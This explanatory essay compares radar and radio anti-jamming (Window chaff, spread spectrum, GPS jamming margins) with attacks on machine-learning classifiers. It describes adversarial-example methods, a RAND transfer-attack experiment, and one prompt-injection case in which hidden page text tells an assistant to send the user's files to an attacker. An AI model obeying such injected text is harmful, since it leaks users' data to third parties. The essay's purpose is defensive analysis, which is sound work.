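# Anti-jamming and flare rejection as a model for defending machine-learning systems against hostile inputs

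## Jamming, decoys and adversarial examples: the terms of the comparison

Electronic warfare is the military contest over the use of radio waves and, by extension, infrared light. One side wants its radios to carry messages, its radars to find aircraft and its missile seekers to stay on their targets. The other side transmits interference, drops decoys or changes how its own vehicles reflect. Each of these actions is an electronic countermeasure (ECM). A design feature or tactic that keeps the radio, radar or seeker working despite them is an electronic counter-countermeasure (ECCM), which armed forces now often call electronic protection.

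Machine-learning systems have a related weakness. A program that labels photographs or answers questions about a document computes its output from its input, so anyone who controls part of the input has some control over the output. Researchers published thousands of papers on such attacks between 2013 and 2020 without finding a general defense. Military engineers have worked on a superficially similar problem for more than eighty years. Whether their solutions would help depends on details, starting with how interference affects a receiver.

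### Two ways to spoil a signal

A radar transmitter sends out a pulse of radio energy, an aircraft reflects a tiny part of it, and the delay before the echo returns gives the aircraft's distance. *Electronics Warfare* (1945), an American government account of the wartime work by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, compares this to a man shouting at a cliff. A second man shouting continuously from the cliff could keep the first from hearing his echo without shouting very loudly, because the echo is so faint by the time it returns. Noise jamming is interference that buries the wanted signal in this way. On a 1940s radar screen, an aircraft usually appeared as a vertical spike, which noise jamming hid among flickering lines that looked like grass.

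Deception jamming, or spoofing, imitates a genuine signal so that the receiver reports something false, such as an aircraft that does not exist or a real one at the wrong distance. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Reading — Electromagnetic Attack* describes noise as denying information and deception as corrupting it. According to a handbook section reproduced by RF Cafe, electronic countermeasures (ECM) are officially either jamming or deception, but people commonly call almost any active kind "jamming". It is therefore worth specifying "noise" or "deception" jamming.

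### Decibels and the jamming-to-signal ratio

Engineers measure the relative strength of jamming with the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S), the power of the interference at the receiver divided by the power of the wanted signal. The ratio can span many powers of ten, so they usually give it in decibels (dB), calculated as ten times its base-10 logarithm. A ratio of 10 is 10 dB, a ratio of 1,000 is 30 dB, and a negative decibel value means the interference is weaker than the signal.

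Take an aircraft that carries its own jammer, at distance $R$ from a radar. The radar transmits power $P_t$ through an antenna of gain $G_t$ (the factor by which the antenna concentrates power in one direction). That power spreads over a sphere of area $4\pi R^2$ on the way out. The aircraft, with radar cross-section $\sigma$, a measure in square metres of how strongly it reflects, sends some of it back, and the echo spreads over $4\pi R^2$ a second time. The power per unit area that returns to the radar is therefore $P_t G_t \sigma/(4\pi R^2)^2$. The jammer's signal makes the trip only once and arrives with $P_j G_j/(4\pi R^2)$. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the formula in the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Demo — Jammer / J/S Explorer*:

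$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_j G_j}{P_t G_t} \times \frac{4\pi R^2}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the radar transmits 100 kilowatts with a gain of 1,000, the jammer transmits 100 watts with a gain of 1, all of it inside the band that the radar receives, and the aircraft has a cross-section of 10 square metres. At 10 kilometres J/S is about 126, or 21 dB. Halving the distance to 5 kilometres cuts it by a factor of four, or 6 dB, to about 31, or 15 dB. A modern radar can still follow a target at a J/S of roughly 10 dB, according to the U.S. Air Force Academy, and in this example the ratio falls to that level at about 2.8 kilometres. Engineers call this the burn-through range. The radar can follow the aircraft inside this range, however skilfully the crew operates the jammer, but not beyond it, even though the jammer transmits only a thousandth of the radar's power.

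### Window over Hamburg

A countermeasure can work without transmitting anything. In the first minutes of 25 July 1943, British bombers on their way to Hamburg began to drop bundles of metal strips, codenamed Window and now called chaff. A strip half as long as a radar's wavelength resonates and returns a strong echo. The Würzburg, the ground radar that directed German guns, searchlights and fighters, worked at 53.5 centimetres, and the night fighters' own Lichtenstein radar at 61, so strips of about 27 centimetres degraded both. Squadron Leader Rob O'Dell, in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, writes that some 746 bombers took part and that the echoes matched those of 11,000. The RAF lost 1.5 per cent of the aircraft it sent that night, compared with 7.2 per cent in a raid on the same city in similar weather a year earlier.

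The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that both air forces had known of the trick well before Hamburg and had held it back for fear that the enemy would copy it. Accounts differ on how far the Germans had prepared. O'Dell writes that Göring, the head of the German air force, forbade further experiments in 1942, including those on a defence. But according to a wartime German timetable, summarised on the web page *Düppel considerations*, a section of the air ministry called for immediate work on counter-countermeasures in October 1942. In January 1943 a test station proposed separating fast bombers from drifting foil by using the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the reflecting object moves. Engineers demonstrated such a device, the Würzlaus, on 10 August 1943, so if the timetable is right, the Germans had the idea before Hamburg but lacked the equipment.

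The Germans changed their tactics sooner. Over the next three raids on Hamburg, all within ten days, British losses rose to 2.2, then 3.6, then 4.1 per cent. German controllers stopped steering each fighter to a single bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on the whole stream, whose route they could follow from the foil clouds. The fighter crews searched by eye. By early 1944 most night fighters carried a new radar, the SN-2, on frequencies that Window did not affect. In January the RAF lost 6.3 per cent of its bombers over Germany. Loss rates are a rough gauge, since no two raids had the same weather or opposition, but the advantage of that first night had clearly worn off within months.

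Window can also serve as both noise and deception. A bundle weighing less than two ounces returned the echo of one bomber, so it acted as a decoy. A long trail of bundles hid the real aircraft in noise. A US Navy textbook chapter, *Countermeasures*, lists chaff corridors as jamming, and random chaff and chaff bursts as deception.

### Classifiers, and inputs that mislead them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. An image classifier passes the brightness values of the pixels through a long formula to produce a score for every category, then chooses the category with the highest score. The formula contains thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them over a large collection of examples that people have already labelled, until the scores mostly agree with the labels. The trained classifier tends to do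 well on inputs that resemble its training examples, but ordinary training does not ensure that it will do well on inputs designed to make it fail.

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, describes the usual method. The attacker calculates how a model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then shifts the pixels in the directions that increase the error. The report cites a famous result in which a vision system labelled a 3D-printed turtle with a special pattern on it as a rifle.

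Without some limit on the attacker the exercise would be pointless. Somebody who may change every pixel as much as he likes can replace the turtle with a photograph of a rifle, and then "rifle" is the right answer. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, the largest change that they assume the attacker can make, under a stated measure of size. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, a common rule is that no pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$:

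$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

A typical $\varepsilon$ is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change that most people would hardly notice. An adversarial patch, by contrast, can be as garish as the attacker wants, but it stays within one region of the scene, as a printed sticker does. Patches are more practical outside the laboratory, because an enemy can seldom adjust every pixel in a distant camera's image, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

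Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, he knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, he can't see inside the model, so he can train a stand-in, construct adversarial examples against it, and hope that they also work on the real target. They often do, and researchers then say that the attack transfers. To measure how much knowledge of the model helps an attacker, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, until it labelled 73 per cent of them correctly. They then attacked it under five different assumptions about what the attacker knew, each time using a simple method that calculates the slope of the error only once. The right-hand column gives the model's robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs it still classified correctly under attack.

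| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Parameters, architecture and training data (white-box) | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

An attacker who had to guess the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) and collect his own training pictures still did about 85 per cent of the damage done by one who knew everything. Secrecy about the model saved the defender ten of the sixty-five points of accuracy that he stood to lose. When the team blurred the attacker's training pictures to mimic an enemy with different cameras, accuracy under attack recovered by only another two points. The researchers tested one small model against one simple attack, and they warn that results will vary.

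Language models, which produce text in response to text, can also be attacked through their inputs. A model that summarises web pages or sorts someone's email typically receives the user's request and the outside material as a single piece of text. An attacker can write into the page, perhaps in white letters on a white background, that the assistant should send the user's files to a certain address, and the model may comply. Hiding instructions in text that the model processes is called prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to calculate slopes and usually has no perturbation budget, since he can write whatever he likes in his own page. A wartime operation codenamed Corona similarly relied on the wording of an order being a poor guide to who gave it. O'Dell recounts that German speakers in England broadcast false orders to German night fighters.

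### Closer to a decoy than to noise

Prompt injection is plainly deception. Adversarial examples are too, though less obviously, and comparing signal power helps to show why. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a change of 8 steps has a power of (8/255)² relative to a pixel at full brightness, or about one thousandth (−30 dB). The noise jammer in the earlier example stopped being effective when its ratio fell to +10 dB, which is ten thousand times higher. The adversarial change doesn't hide the picture's content, and a person can still read it easily. Random noise of the same strength usually doesn't change an ordinary classifier's answer. The adversarial change works because its pattern fits the model, much as a strip of Window worked because its length fitted the radar, and an attacker can often choose which wrong answer the model gives.

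The comparison has limits. A good false echo matches a real one on every measurement the radar makes, whereas the turtle looks like a rifle to the classifier but to almost no human. Deception jammers also need a lot of power. The U.S. Air Force Academy notes that techniques which pull a radar's tracking away from the true target rely on a high jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S), and are the first to fail as the aircraft gets closer. An adversarial change needs only a thousandth of the signal. A defence that works by making the attacker use more power would therefore have to raise the requirement much more in machine learning than in radar.

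Attacks with the same purpose can also use different methods. Zhang and colleagues distinguish stealth, in which an enemy hides an object so that the system misses it, from decoys, which flood the system with false detections and wear out the people who must check them. A patch that makes a classifier overlook a vehicle produces the same result as a noise jammer, an empty report, but does so by deception.

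### When a defence can transfer

Zhang and colleagues, the same RAND team, have already proposed electronic warfare as a model, writing that American experience with it in the Second World War "might serve as a reasonable reference point" for AI and its possible fragility. They mainly draw a lesson about speed and do not go through the anti-jamming techniques one by one. They are also fairly unworried about the threat, because they think hiding things from military AI by adversarial means is hard in practice and ordinary methods are often cheaper and work better. The comparison seems to have had little published discussion, for or against, beyond their report.

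The comparison as a whole is too loose for an engineer to know what to borrow. Each defence works under particular conditions, and an engineer can identify most of them by asking four questions.

One term of the comparison is what the attacker knows. Spread-spectrum radio gets its processing gain against a jammer (the factor by which the receiver improves the ratio of signal to interference) from a code that the jammer does not have. Similarly, the British had to know the German radar wavelengths before they could cut the strips for Window. When a defence relies on a secret, the comparison depends on whether a machine-learning system has an equivalent secret and whether an attacker can succeed without it, as the black-box attacker in the RAND experiment largely could.

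It also matters who controls the sender. A radar's owner designs both the pulse and the receiver, and can move both to a new frequency, as the Germans did with the SN-2. The operators of two friendly radios can agree on a code in advance. But the designer of a camera system that reads road signs does not control the signs, and the designer of a heat-seeking missile does not control the engine it follows.

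Jamming and adversarial examples also differ in what limits the attacker. A jammer's power is physically limited, because an aircraft can carry only so heavy a transmitter, and covering more frequencies spreads that power more thinly. *Countermeasures* gives the example of 1,000 watts, which comes to 100 watts per megahertz when spread over 10 megahertz, but only 10 watts per megahertz over 100. The perturbation budget plays the same part in the mathematics of adversarial examples, but it is an assumption that researchers make, and a real attacker can exceed it by using a larger sticker.

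The last question is whether defences fail independently. Suppose two defences each stop 90 per cent of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, 1 per cent of attacks get past both. If the same attacks defeat both, 10 per cent get through and the second defence adds nothing. One defence can also interfere with another. The Germans put 13 anti-jamming attachments for the Würzburg radar into service, according to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy. Some shifted the radar's frequency to escape an American noise jammer called Carpet, and others picked out moving targets from Window, but operators had difficulty using both kinds at once. American bombers used Carpet and Window together, so a radar protected against one remained exposed to the other.

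## Spread spectrum: how a shared secret dilutes a jammer's power

In spread-spectrum radio, the sender uses a secret code to spread a narrow signal over a much wider band. *The Origins of Spread-Spectrum Communications* (Scholtz, 1982), the standard history of the technique, gives it three defining characteristics. First, the carrier, the wave that carries the data, is unpredictable or pseudorandom (it looks random, but a machine with the right instructions can reproduce it). Second, the carrier's bandwidth is much greater than that of the data. Third, the receiver recovers the data by correlation, which means multiplying the incoming signal by a synchronised copy of the carrier and adding up the products.

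*Theory of Spread-Spectrum Communications* (Pickholtz, Schilling and Milstein, 1982) defines spread spectrum as the use of a code, independent of the data, to spread a signal over a wider band than the data needs. This definition excludes ordinary FM radio. An FM signal also takes up more of the spectrum than the sound it carries, but the sound itself determines how the signal moves within the band.

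### One bit through a direct-sequence link

In a direct-sequence system, the spreading code is a string of +1s and −1s, called chips, that runs much faster than the data. Suppose a sender using eight chips per bit transmits the bit −1 while a jammer sends a steady signal with twice the amplitude, and therefore four times the power (6 dB more).

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
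| Spreading code | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | |
| Transmitted (bit × code) | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | |
| Jammer | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | |
| Received | +1 | +1 | +3 | +1 | +3 | +3 | +1 | +1 | +14 |
| Received × code | +1 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −3 | −3 | +1 | +1 | −4 |

The sender multiplies the bit by each chip and transmits the eight products. The jammer adds +2 to each, so all eight received values are positive, and a receiver that just added them up would get the bit wrong. The intended receiver first multiplies each value by the matching chip. A chip times itself is always +1, so this step turns the wanted signal back into eight copies of −1, which sum to −8. It also flips the sign of the jammer's +2 wherever the chip is −1, so most of the jamming cancels, leaving +4. The total is −4, and the receiver correctly decides on −1. Without the code, the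 sender would have transmitted −1 eight times, and the receiver would have got +1 eight times and decided on the wrong bit.

With only eight chips, the outcome depends heavily on chance. A code with seven +1s would have let +12 of the jamming through and reversed the decision. Longer codes make this rare. Pickholtz and colleagues work out the case of 200 random chips per bit and a steady jammer with nine times the signal's power, and the chance of an error is roughly one in a million.

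### Deriving the gain

The jammer in the example sent the same value every time. A smarter jammer could vary its signal, concentrate it in a few chips or imitate a typical code, but for a geometrical reason none of these helps on average.

We can treat the $N$ chips of one bit as the coordinates of a vector in $N$-dimensional space. The spreading code is a unit vector $c$ in that space. The sender transmits $+\sqrt{E_b}\,c$ or $-\sqrt{E_b}\,c$, where $E_b$ is the energy of the bit. The jammer chooses a vector $j$ to add, with total energy $E_J = \sum_k j_k^2$. Correlation measures how far the received vector extends along $c$, so only the component of $j$ along $c$ can affect the result.

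Suppose first that $c$ is picked at random from $N$ perpendicular directions, and that the jammer doesn't know which one was picked. By Pythagoras's theorem, the energies the jammer puts into the $N$ directions add up to $E_J$. Their average is therefore $E_J/N$, whether the jammer spreads its energy evenly or puts all of it into one direction.

A direct-sequence code works slightly differently, because the sender chooses each coordinate of $c$ as $+1/\sqrt{N}$ or $-1/\sqrt{N}$ by the equivalent of a coin toss. The average comes out the same. The product $c_i c_k$ averages zero when $i$ and $k$ differ, and equals $1/N$ when they are the same, so

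$$\mathbb{E}\big[(j\cdot c)^2\big] = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} j_i\, j_k\, \mathbb{E}[c_i c_k] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k j_k^2 = \frac{E_J}{N}$$

Correlation preserves all of the wanted signal's energy and raises the ratio of signal to interference from $E_b/E_J$ at the antenna to $N E_b/E_J$. This factor of $N$, called the processing gain, is as effective against one jammer as an $N$-fold increase in the transmitter's power. Pickholtz and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the sender chooses among $D$ perpendicular signals hidden in $n$ dimensions and the gain is $n/D$.

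Engineers more often describe this in terms of frequency. When the receiver multiplies the incoming signal by the code, the wanted signal returns to the narrow band of the original data, while the code's rapid flips spread the interference over a wide band. A narrow filter then keeps the signal and rejects nearly all the interference. In an example from Viterbi, a co-founder of Qualcomm, the data runs at 10,000 bits per second and the code at a million chips per second, which cuts the jammer's effect by a factor of 100. He compares the result to the solution of a game between communicator and jammer, in which the communicator picks the method that does best against the worst possible interference.

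The proof assumes that the jammer chooses $j$ without knowing $c$ and that the jammer's energy is finite. A jammer who knows the code can point $j$ along it, so that $(j\cdot c)^2 = E_J$, and the gain disappears. The random electrical noise in any receiver violates the second assumption, because it puts the same energy into every direction, however many there are. Spreading a signal therefore does nothing against this noise, as Pickholtz and colleagues point out.

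Real circuits also limit the gain. If a receiver's multiplier is slightly unbalanced, it multiplies by the code plus a small constant, and the constant lets some of the jamming through unspread. According to Scholtz, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California could build multipliers good enough for gains near 40 dB in the mid-1950s.

### Hopping between frequencies

In frequency hopping, the other main method, the sender transmits an ordinary narrow signal but keeps moving it to a new frequency. A pseudorandom sequence picks the frequencies, and the receiver uses its own copy of the sequence to follow the signal. The signal is easy to see at any instant, but its next frequency is secret.

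Scholtz describes both methods with a single number, the multiplicity factor, which counts the essentially orthogonal formats in which the sender could transmit a given piece of data. Formats are orthogonal when a receiver set for one does not respond to another. A jammer must guess which format is in use or divide its power among all of them. The multiplicity factor is near one for conventional radio systems and typically in the thousands for spread-spectrum systems. It equals the nominal processing gain, before any equipment losses.

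| Method | What the code controls | Multiplicity factor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sequence | The sign of each chip | Bit time ÷ chip time |
| Frequency hopping, one bit per hop | The frequency of each hop | Hop time × range of frequencies |
| Time hopping | The moment of each short pulse | Average pulse spacing ÷ pulse width |

The same gain can have different effects in practice. A direct-sequence code spreads a jammer's energy thinly over every bit. A hopping signal resembles the first case in the derivation, where $c$ is one of $N$ separate directions. A jammer that stays on one frequency misses the signal most of the time but hits it with full power when it lands there. With 100 frequencies the gain is 20 dB, which Pickholtz and colleagues say "seems fairly good", but a strong jammer on a single frequency still ruins about one bit in a hundred, an error rate they call unacceptable. Hopping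 systems therefore need error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that the receiver can repair the few that are lost. Natural tactics against hopping include jamming part of the band and following the signal from one frequency to the next.

According to Mankowski's *Direct Sequence Spread Spectrum* (2000), hopping is easier to synchronise and less likely to let a nearby transmitter drown out a distant one. In 1982 it also offered the highest achievable multiplicity, provided the user could get a wide enough band.

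### What 43 decibels buys a GPS receiver

Satellite navigation gives a sense of the numbers. Each satellite of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) sends civil users a direct-sequence signal at 1.023 million chips per second. The signal carries a message about the satellite's orbit and clock at only 50 bits per second. Dividing one rate by the other gives 20,460 chips per bit:

$$10\log_{10}\frac{1{,}023{,}000}{50} = 10\log_{10} 20{,}460 \approx 43\ \text{dB}$$

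Mankowski puts the gain at 30 dB. The difference comes from how many repetitions of the code are counted. The civil code repeats every 1,023 chips, or once a millisecond, and correlating over one repetition gives a gain of 1,023, which is 30 dB. But a data bit lasts for 20 repetitions, and a receiver can add them together for another 13 dB. The tractor maker John Deere built a receiver that does this, summing its one-millisecond correlations over the full 20 milliseconds of a bit, according to the company's *Sapphire Jamming Test Report* (2007).

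A receiver can't spend all 43 dB on resisting a jammer, because the signal must still stand clear of the interference after correlation, and the equipment wastes some of the gain. What remains is the jamming margin:

$$M_J = G_p - \left[L + \left(\frac{S}{N}\right)_{\text{out}}\right]$$

Here $G_p$ is the processing gain, $L$ the losses, and $(S/N)_{\text{out}}$ the signal-to-noise ratio that the receiver needs at its output, all in decibels. With losses of 2 dB and a required ratio of 10 dB, both plausible round numbers, the margin is 43 − 12 = 31 dB. The receiver can still read the message when the jamming at its antenna is about 1,260 times as strong as the signal.

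This margin is small in absolute terms because the signal is so weak. A GPS transmission arrives from about 20,000 kilometres away with a power of about $10^{-16}$ watts, so the receiver tolerates about $1.3\times10^{-13}$ watts of jamming. If jammer and receiver both have simple antennas and a clear line of sight, the power received from a jammer of power $P$ at distance $d$ is $P(\lambda/4\pi d)^2$, where the wavelength $\lambda$ is 19 centimetres. Half a milliwatt is therefore enough to use up the margin at one kilometre, and one watt is enough at about 40 kilometres.

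Buildings and hills shorten these distances considerably, but tests also show that jamming GPS takes little power. GPS World's *Know Your Enemy* reports tests of 18 civil GPS jammers that consumed between a fraction of a watt and several watts. Such devices sell for between a few tens of dollars and several hundred. Sellers advertised ranges of a few metres to several tens of metres, but the true ranges were significantly greater. *Jamming GPS* reports that a Russian company announced in 1997 that it could supply a much stronger jammer, able to block civil receivers within 200 kilometres. By the formula above, that would take only about 22 watts against an aircraft in plain view. The processing gain multiplies the ratio of signal power to jamming power by 20,460, but for a GPS satellite that ratio is extremely small to begin with.

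The civil code isn't secret either. The American government approved the signal's specification, *NAVSTAR GPS Space Segment/Navigation User Segment Interfaces* (Anthony, 2022), for unlimited public release. The 43 dB therefore protects a receiver only from interference that doesn't use the code. A transmitter that sends the same code, lined up with the real signal to within about a microsecond, benefits from the correlation too, which makes it possible to fake a GPS signal.

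### An idea with many inventors

Engineers developed the parts of spread spectrum separately over several decades, usually for other purposes. The earliest American spread-spectrum patent that Scholtz found dates from 1924. Its inventor, Alfred Goldsmith, spread short-wave signals over a range of frequencies to stop them from fading, but his receiver did not use correlation. Price (1983), in *Further Notes and Anecdotes on Spread-Spectrum Origins*, adds a 1930 invention for secret communication whose receiver generated its own reference signal to undo the spreading.

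Gustav Guanella of the Swiss company Brown, Boveri went further in 1938, when he filed a patent on a radar that transmits noise, or a tone whose frequency varies rapidly over a wide band, and keeps a copy of the signal. The radar delays the copy until it lines up with the returning echo, and the delay gives the distance. According to Scholtz, the patent contains all the technical characteristics of a modern spread-spectrum radar, including better performance against interference. American researchers hardly noticed it, and more than ten years later an MIT study was investigating the same idea.

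The best-known inventors are the film actress Hedy Lamarr and the composer George Antheil, who applied for a patent in June 1941 and received it in August 1942. They proposed to steer torpedoes by a radio link that hopped among 88 frequencies, with matching perforated paper rolls, like those of a player piano, keeping the two ends in step. The American Physical Society notes that the idea was not entirely new, since Nikola Tesla had alluded to frequency hopping in patents of 1900 and 1903, and other inventors obtained related patents in 1920, 1939 and 1940. eeNews Europe's *A Short History of Spread Spectrum* adds that an early standard textbook, *Wireless Telegraphy*, had a section on it. The US Navy thought the clockwork too bulky and unreliable. In a recollection from 2017, Scholtz explains that Lamarr doesn't appear in the 1982 history because Robert Price, who helped with the research,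 came across the patent about six months before the history was finished and asked to announce it himself. The patent was early and the design complete, but the systems that armed forces later used seem to descend from other work.

Most of that work began with radar. By the end of the war the Germans were developing a radar called Reisslaus that changed frequency with every pulse. Scholtz repeats an estimate that up to 90 per cent of Germany's available electronic engineers at one time worked on an anti-jamming programme, which failed. American jamming specialists at Harvard concluded after the war that the best protection was "simply good engineering design and the spreading of the operating frequencies".

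The first post-war communication systems had to give two distant stations the same noise. Mortimer Rogoff, an engineer at the American company ITT, took 1,440 numbers from the Manhattan telephone directory, plotted two digits from each around a circle, and transferred the drawing to film. When the film wheel turned in front of a slit, the light passing through flickered in a pattern that looked random but was repeatable. A second wheel made from the same drawing could reproduce the flicker at the receiver. In August 1950, ITT showed visitors from the US Air Force that the wheels could recover signals 35 dB below the noise, or more than 3,000 times weaker.

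Late in 1952 the company tested the wheels between California and New Jersey. Robert Whittle, one of the engineers, recalled that during a magnetic storm they got messages across with 25 watts when a conventional 50-kilowatt transmitter could not, but the test results had not been published when Scholtz wrote. Secrecy orders held back the patent until 1979.

### Sending the code alongside the data

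Transmitting the code seemed to be an easier way to give it to the receiver. A transmitted-reference system sends a noise carrier twice, once plain and once with the data on it. The two versions can travel on different frequencies, or one slightly after the other. The receiver multiplies them together and adds up the result. Neither station has to store anything or synchronise its clock with the other's, and the carrier can be genuine noise, which no jammer can predict.

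According to Scholtz, such a system has a multiplicity of twice the product of the bit time and the carrier's bandwidth if the jammer can't use the reference channel. With 20-millisecond bits and a noise carrier 10 kilohertz wide, the multiplicity is 400, or 26 dB. If the jammer has access to both channels, the multiplicity falls to one and the anti-jamming advantage disappears.

The reason is that the receiver has no independent copy of the carrier. It correlates whatever arrives on the two channels. A jammer can send any waveform $w$ on both channels at once. The product $w^2$ is never negative, so it builds up in the receiver as the genuine signal does. The jammer doesn't need to copy the sender's noise, or even listen to it. Bernard Pankowski, an Army captain studying at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), observed in a secret 1952 master's thesis that two plain sine waves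 would be enough if their frequencies were the right distance apart.

Perfect randomness did not protect transmitted-reference systems, because the receiver had nothing that the jammer lacked. Every remedy restored some kind of secret shared in advance. William Hansen, who worked on radar at MIT during the war, had already proposed in a 1943 patent application that both stations pass the reference through a filter whose structure changed on a timetable known only to them. Pankowski suggested, among other things, making one of the two channels hop in frequency so that the jammer wouldn't know the separation between them. Even without a jammer, the reference picked up noise on its way, which made the correlation poorer. After jamming tests confirmed that these systems were vulnerable, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory stopped work on them and turned to systems in which each station generates the code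 itself.

### Stored codes in service, and codes that can be broken

The laboratory's F9C, a long-range teleprinter link for the US Army, went on the air in 1954. It spread each 22-millisecond bit over 10 kilohertz, for a multiplicity of about 220, or 23 dB, and operators changed the code with punched cards. In coast-to-coast tests the next year, with jammers in Hawaii and Iowa, it withstood about 17 dB more interference than an ordinary link. Most of the shortfall arose because the ionosphere, the layer of the upper atmosphere that reflects short waves, returned several copies of the signal at slightly different times, and the receiver could use only one or two of them. A later addition called Rake combined the copies and recovered the full 23 dB.

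BLADES, a frequency-hopping system, had perhaps the best test, because outsiders did the jamming. The US Navy installed it on the command ship *Mount McKinley* in 1963. Scholtz reports that when the ship met deliberate jamming in the Mediterranean, BLADES was its only useful communication link.

All these systems replaced random noise with a machine-generated code, and the derivation of the gain holds only as long as the jammer can't predict that code. The most popular code generator was the linear feedback shift register, a row of binary storage cells that passes its contents along one step at a time and computes each new entry from the old ones. With 100 cells, it can run for about $10^{30}$ chips before repeating. The output passes the usual statistical tests for randomness, but each chip is a simple linear function of earlier ones. Pickholtz and colleagues calculate that a listener who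 collects 198 consecutive chips from a register of this size can reconstruct the entire sequence by solving 198 linear equations. JPL saw a related danger in a missile-guidance link it was designing, and in 1955 it hired a graduate student, Lloyd Welch, to study nonlinear codes.

The question also caused an argument over the ARC-50, a direct-sequence aircraft radio that the US Air Force was developing in the late 1950s. The National Security Agency held that a spreading code had to be cryptographically secure to guarantee any resistance to jamming, and Lincoln Laboratory had shown that the proposed code was easy to break. Lloyd Higginbotham, who worked on the radio for the Air Force, thought the criticism unfair, since the system was "still better than anything else then in existence". Both sides had a point, because a breakable code keeps its full gain against a jammer who hasn't broken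 it, but its gain falls to 1 against a jammer who has.

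## The same geometry with the secret known: why small changes to an input mislead a classifier

An image classifier is in much the same position as a spread-spectrum receiver whose code the jammer already has. The likeness is closest for a linear classifier that chooses between two categories. It multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks one category if the total is positive and the other if it is negative:

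$$s(x) = w\cdot x + b$$

This is correlation, with the list of weights $w$ in place of the spreading code. But a spreading code is random and secret, whereas the weights are learned from the training data and stay the same for every input. Anyone who has the model can read them.

### The factor of N changes sides

Scale the weights so that $w$ has length 1, and let an attacker add a perturbation $\eta$ of length $e$ to an input with $N$ values. The score changes by $w\cdot\eta$. An attacker who knows $w$ points the perturbation straight along it and moves the score by the full $e$. For random noise of the same length, the calculation behind the processing gain applies with the roles exchanged. There the jamming was fixed and the code random, whereas here the weights are fixed and the noise is random:

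$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\eta)^2\big] = \frac{e^2}{N}$$

Noise therefore typically moves the score by only $e/\sqrt{N}$. To move it as far as the crafted perturbation does, the noise must be $\sqrt{N}$ times as long, which takes $N$ times the power.

| Input | N | Advantage over noise |
|---|---|---|
| Short radio signal, 128 samples of two numbers each | 256 | 24 dB |
| Handwritten digit, 28 × 28 grey pixels | 784 | 29 dB |
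| CIFAR-10 photograph, 32 × 32 pixels in three colours | 3,072 | 35 dB |
| Larger photograph, 224 × 224 pixels in three colours | 150,528 | 52 dB |

The civil GPS signal has a gain of 43 dB, which puts it between the last two rows. In GPS this factor protects the receiver, but in a classifier it measures how much knowing the weights helps an attacker. High dimension gives an advantage to whoever knows the secret, and the designer of a linear classifier has no secret that the attacker doesn't also know.

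The factor of $N$ compares two perturbations with each other, so it doesn't show that either is small relative to the picture. In the eight-chip radio example, a steady jammer with four times the signal's power failed to reverse the bit. A jammer who knew the code could have reversed the bit by sending the code at 1.1 times the signal's amplitude. He would still have needed more amplitude than the signal, because all of a spread-spectrum signal lies along its code. A classifier can be misled by a change that is much smaller relative to the input, because very little of a photograph lies along the classifier's weights.

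*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found that changes with an average length of 0.38, measured with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, were enough to mislead an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. A picture with typical pixel values of about one half has a length of $0.5\sqrt{3072}$, or about 28, so the change is about 37 dB weaker than the picture. If the factor of $N$ holds for this network, random noise would need to be 35 dB stronger than the change to mislead it, which would make the noise almost as strong as the picture.

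### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to these examples because they are too linear. Designers choose components that respond in nearly straight lines because such networks are easier to train, but a straight-line response lets many tiny changes add up. When researchers first found adversarial examples in deep networks, they suspected that the networks were too irregular or had memorised their training data.

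Their version of the argument allows each pixel to change by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker moves every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the picture has $N$ pixels and the weights have an average size of $m$, the score moves by $\varepsilon m N$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels. With random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the total grows only with $\sqrt{N}$. The power advantage is again $N$ if all the weights are equally large, and about 2 dB less if they follow a bell curve.

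Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the hiding of messages in ordinary pictures. Like a correlation receiver, the model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when the rest of the picture is far stronger.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. With $\varepsilon$ at a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate rose to 99 per cent. That is a large step, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. For deep networks, the paper uses the fast gradient sign method, which changes the input in a single step that follows the slope of the error. This method caused errors 89.4 per cent of the time on a network that read all ten digits. In a well-known case, a step of 0.007 per pixel made a network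 classify a panda as a gibbon.

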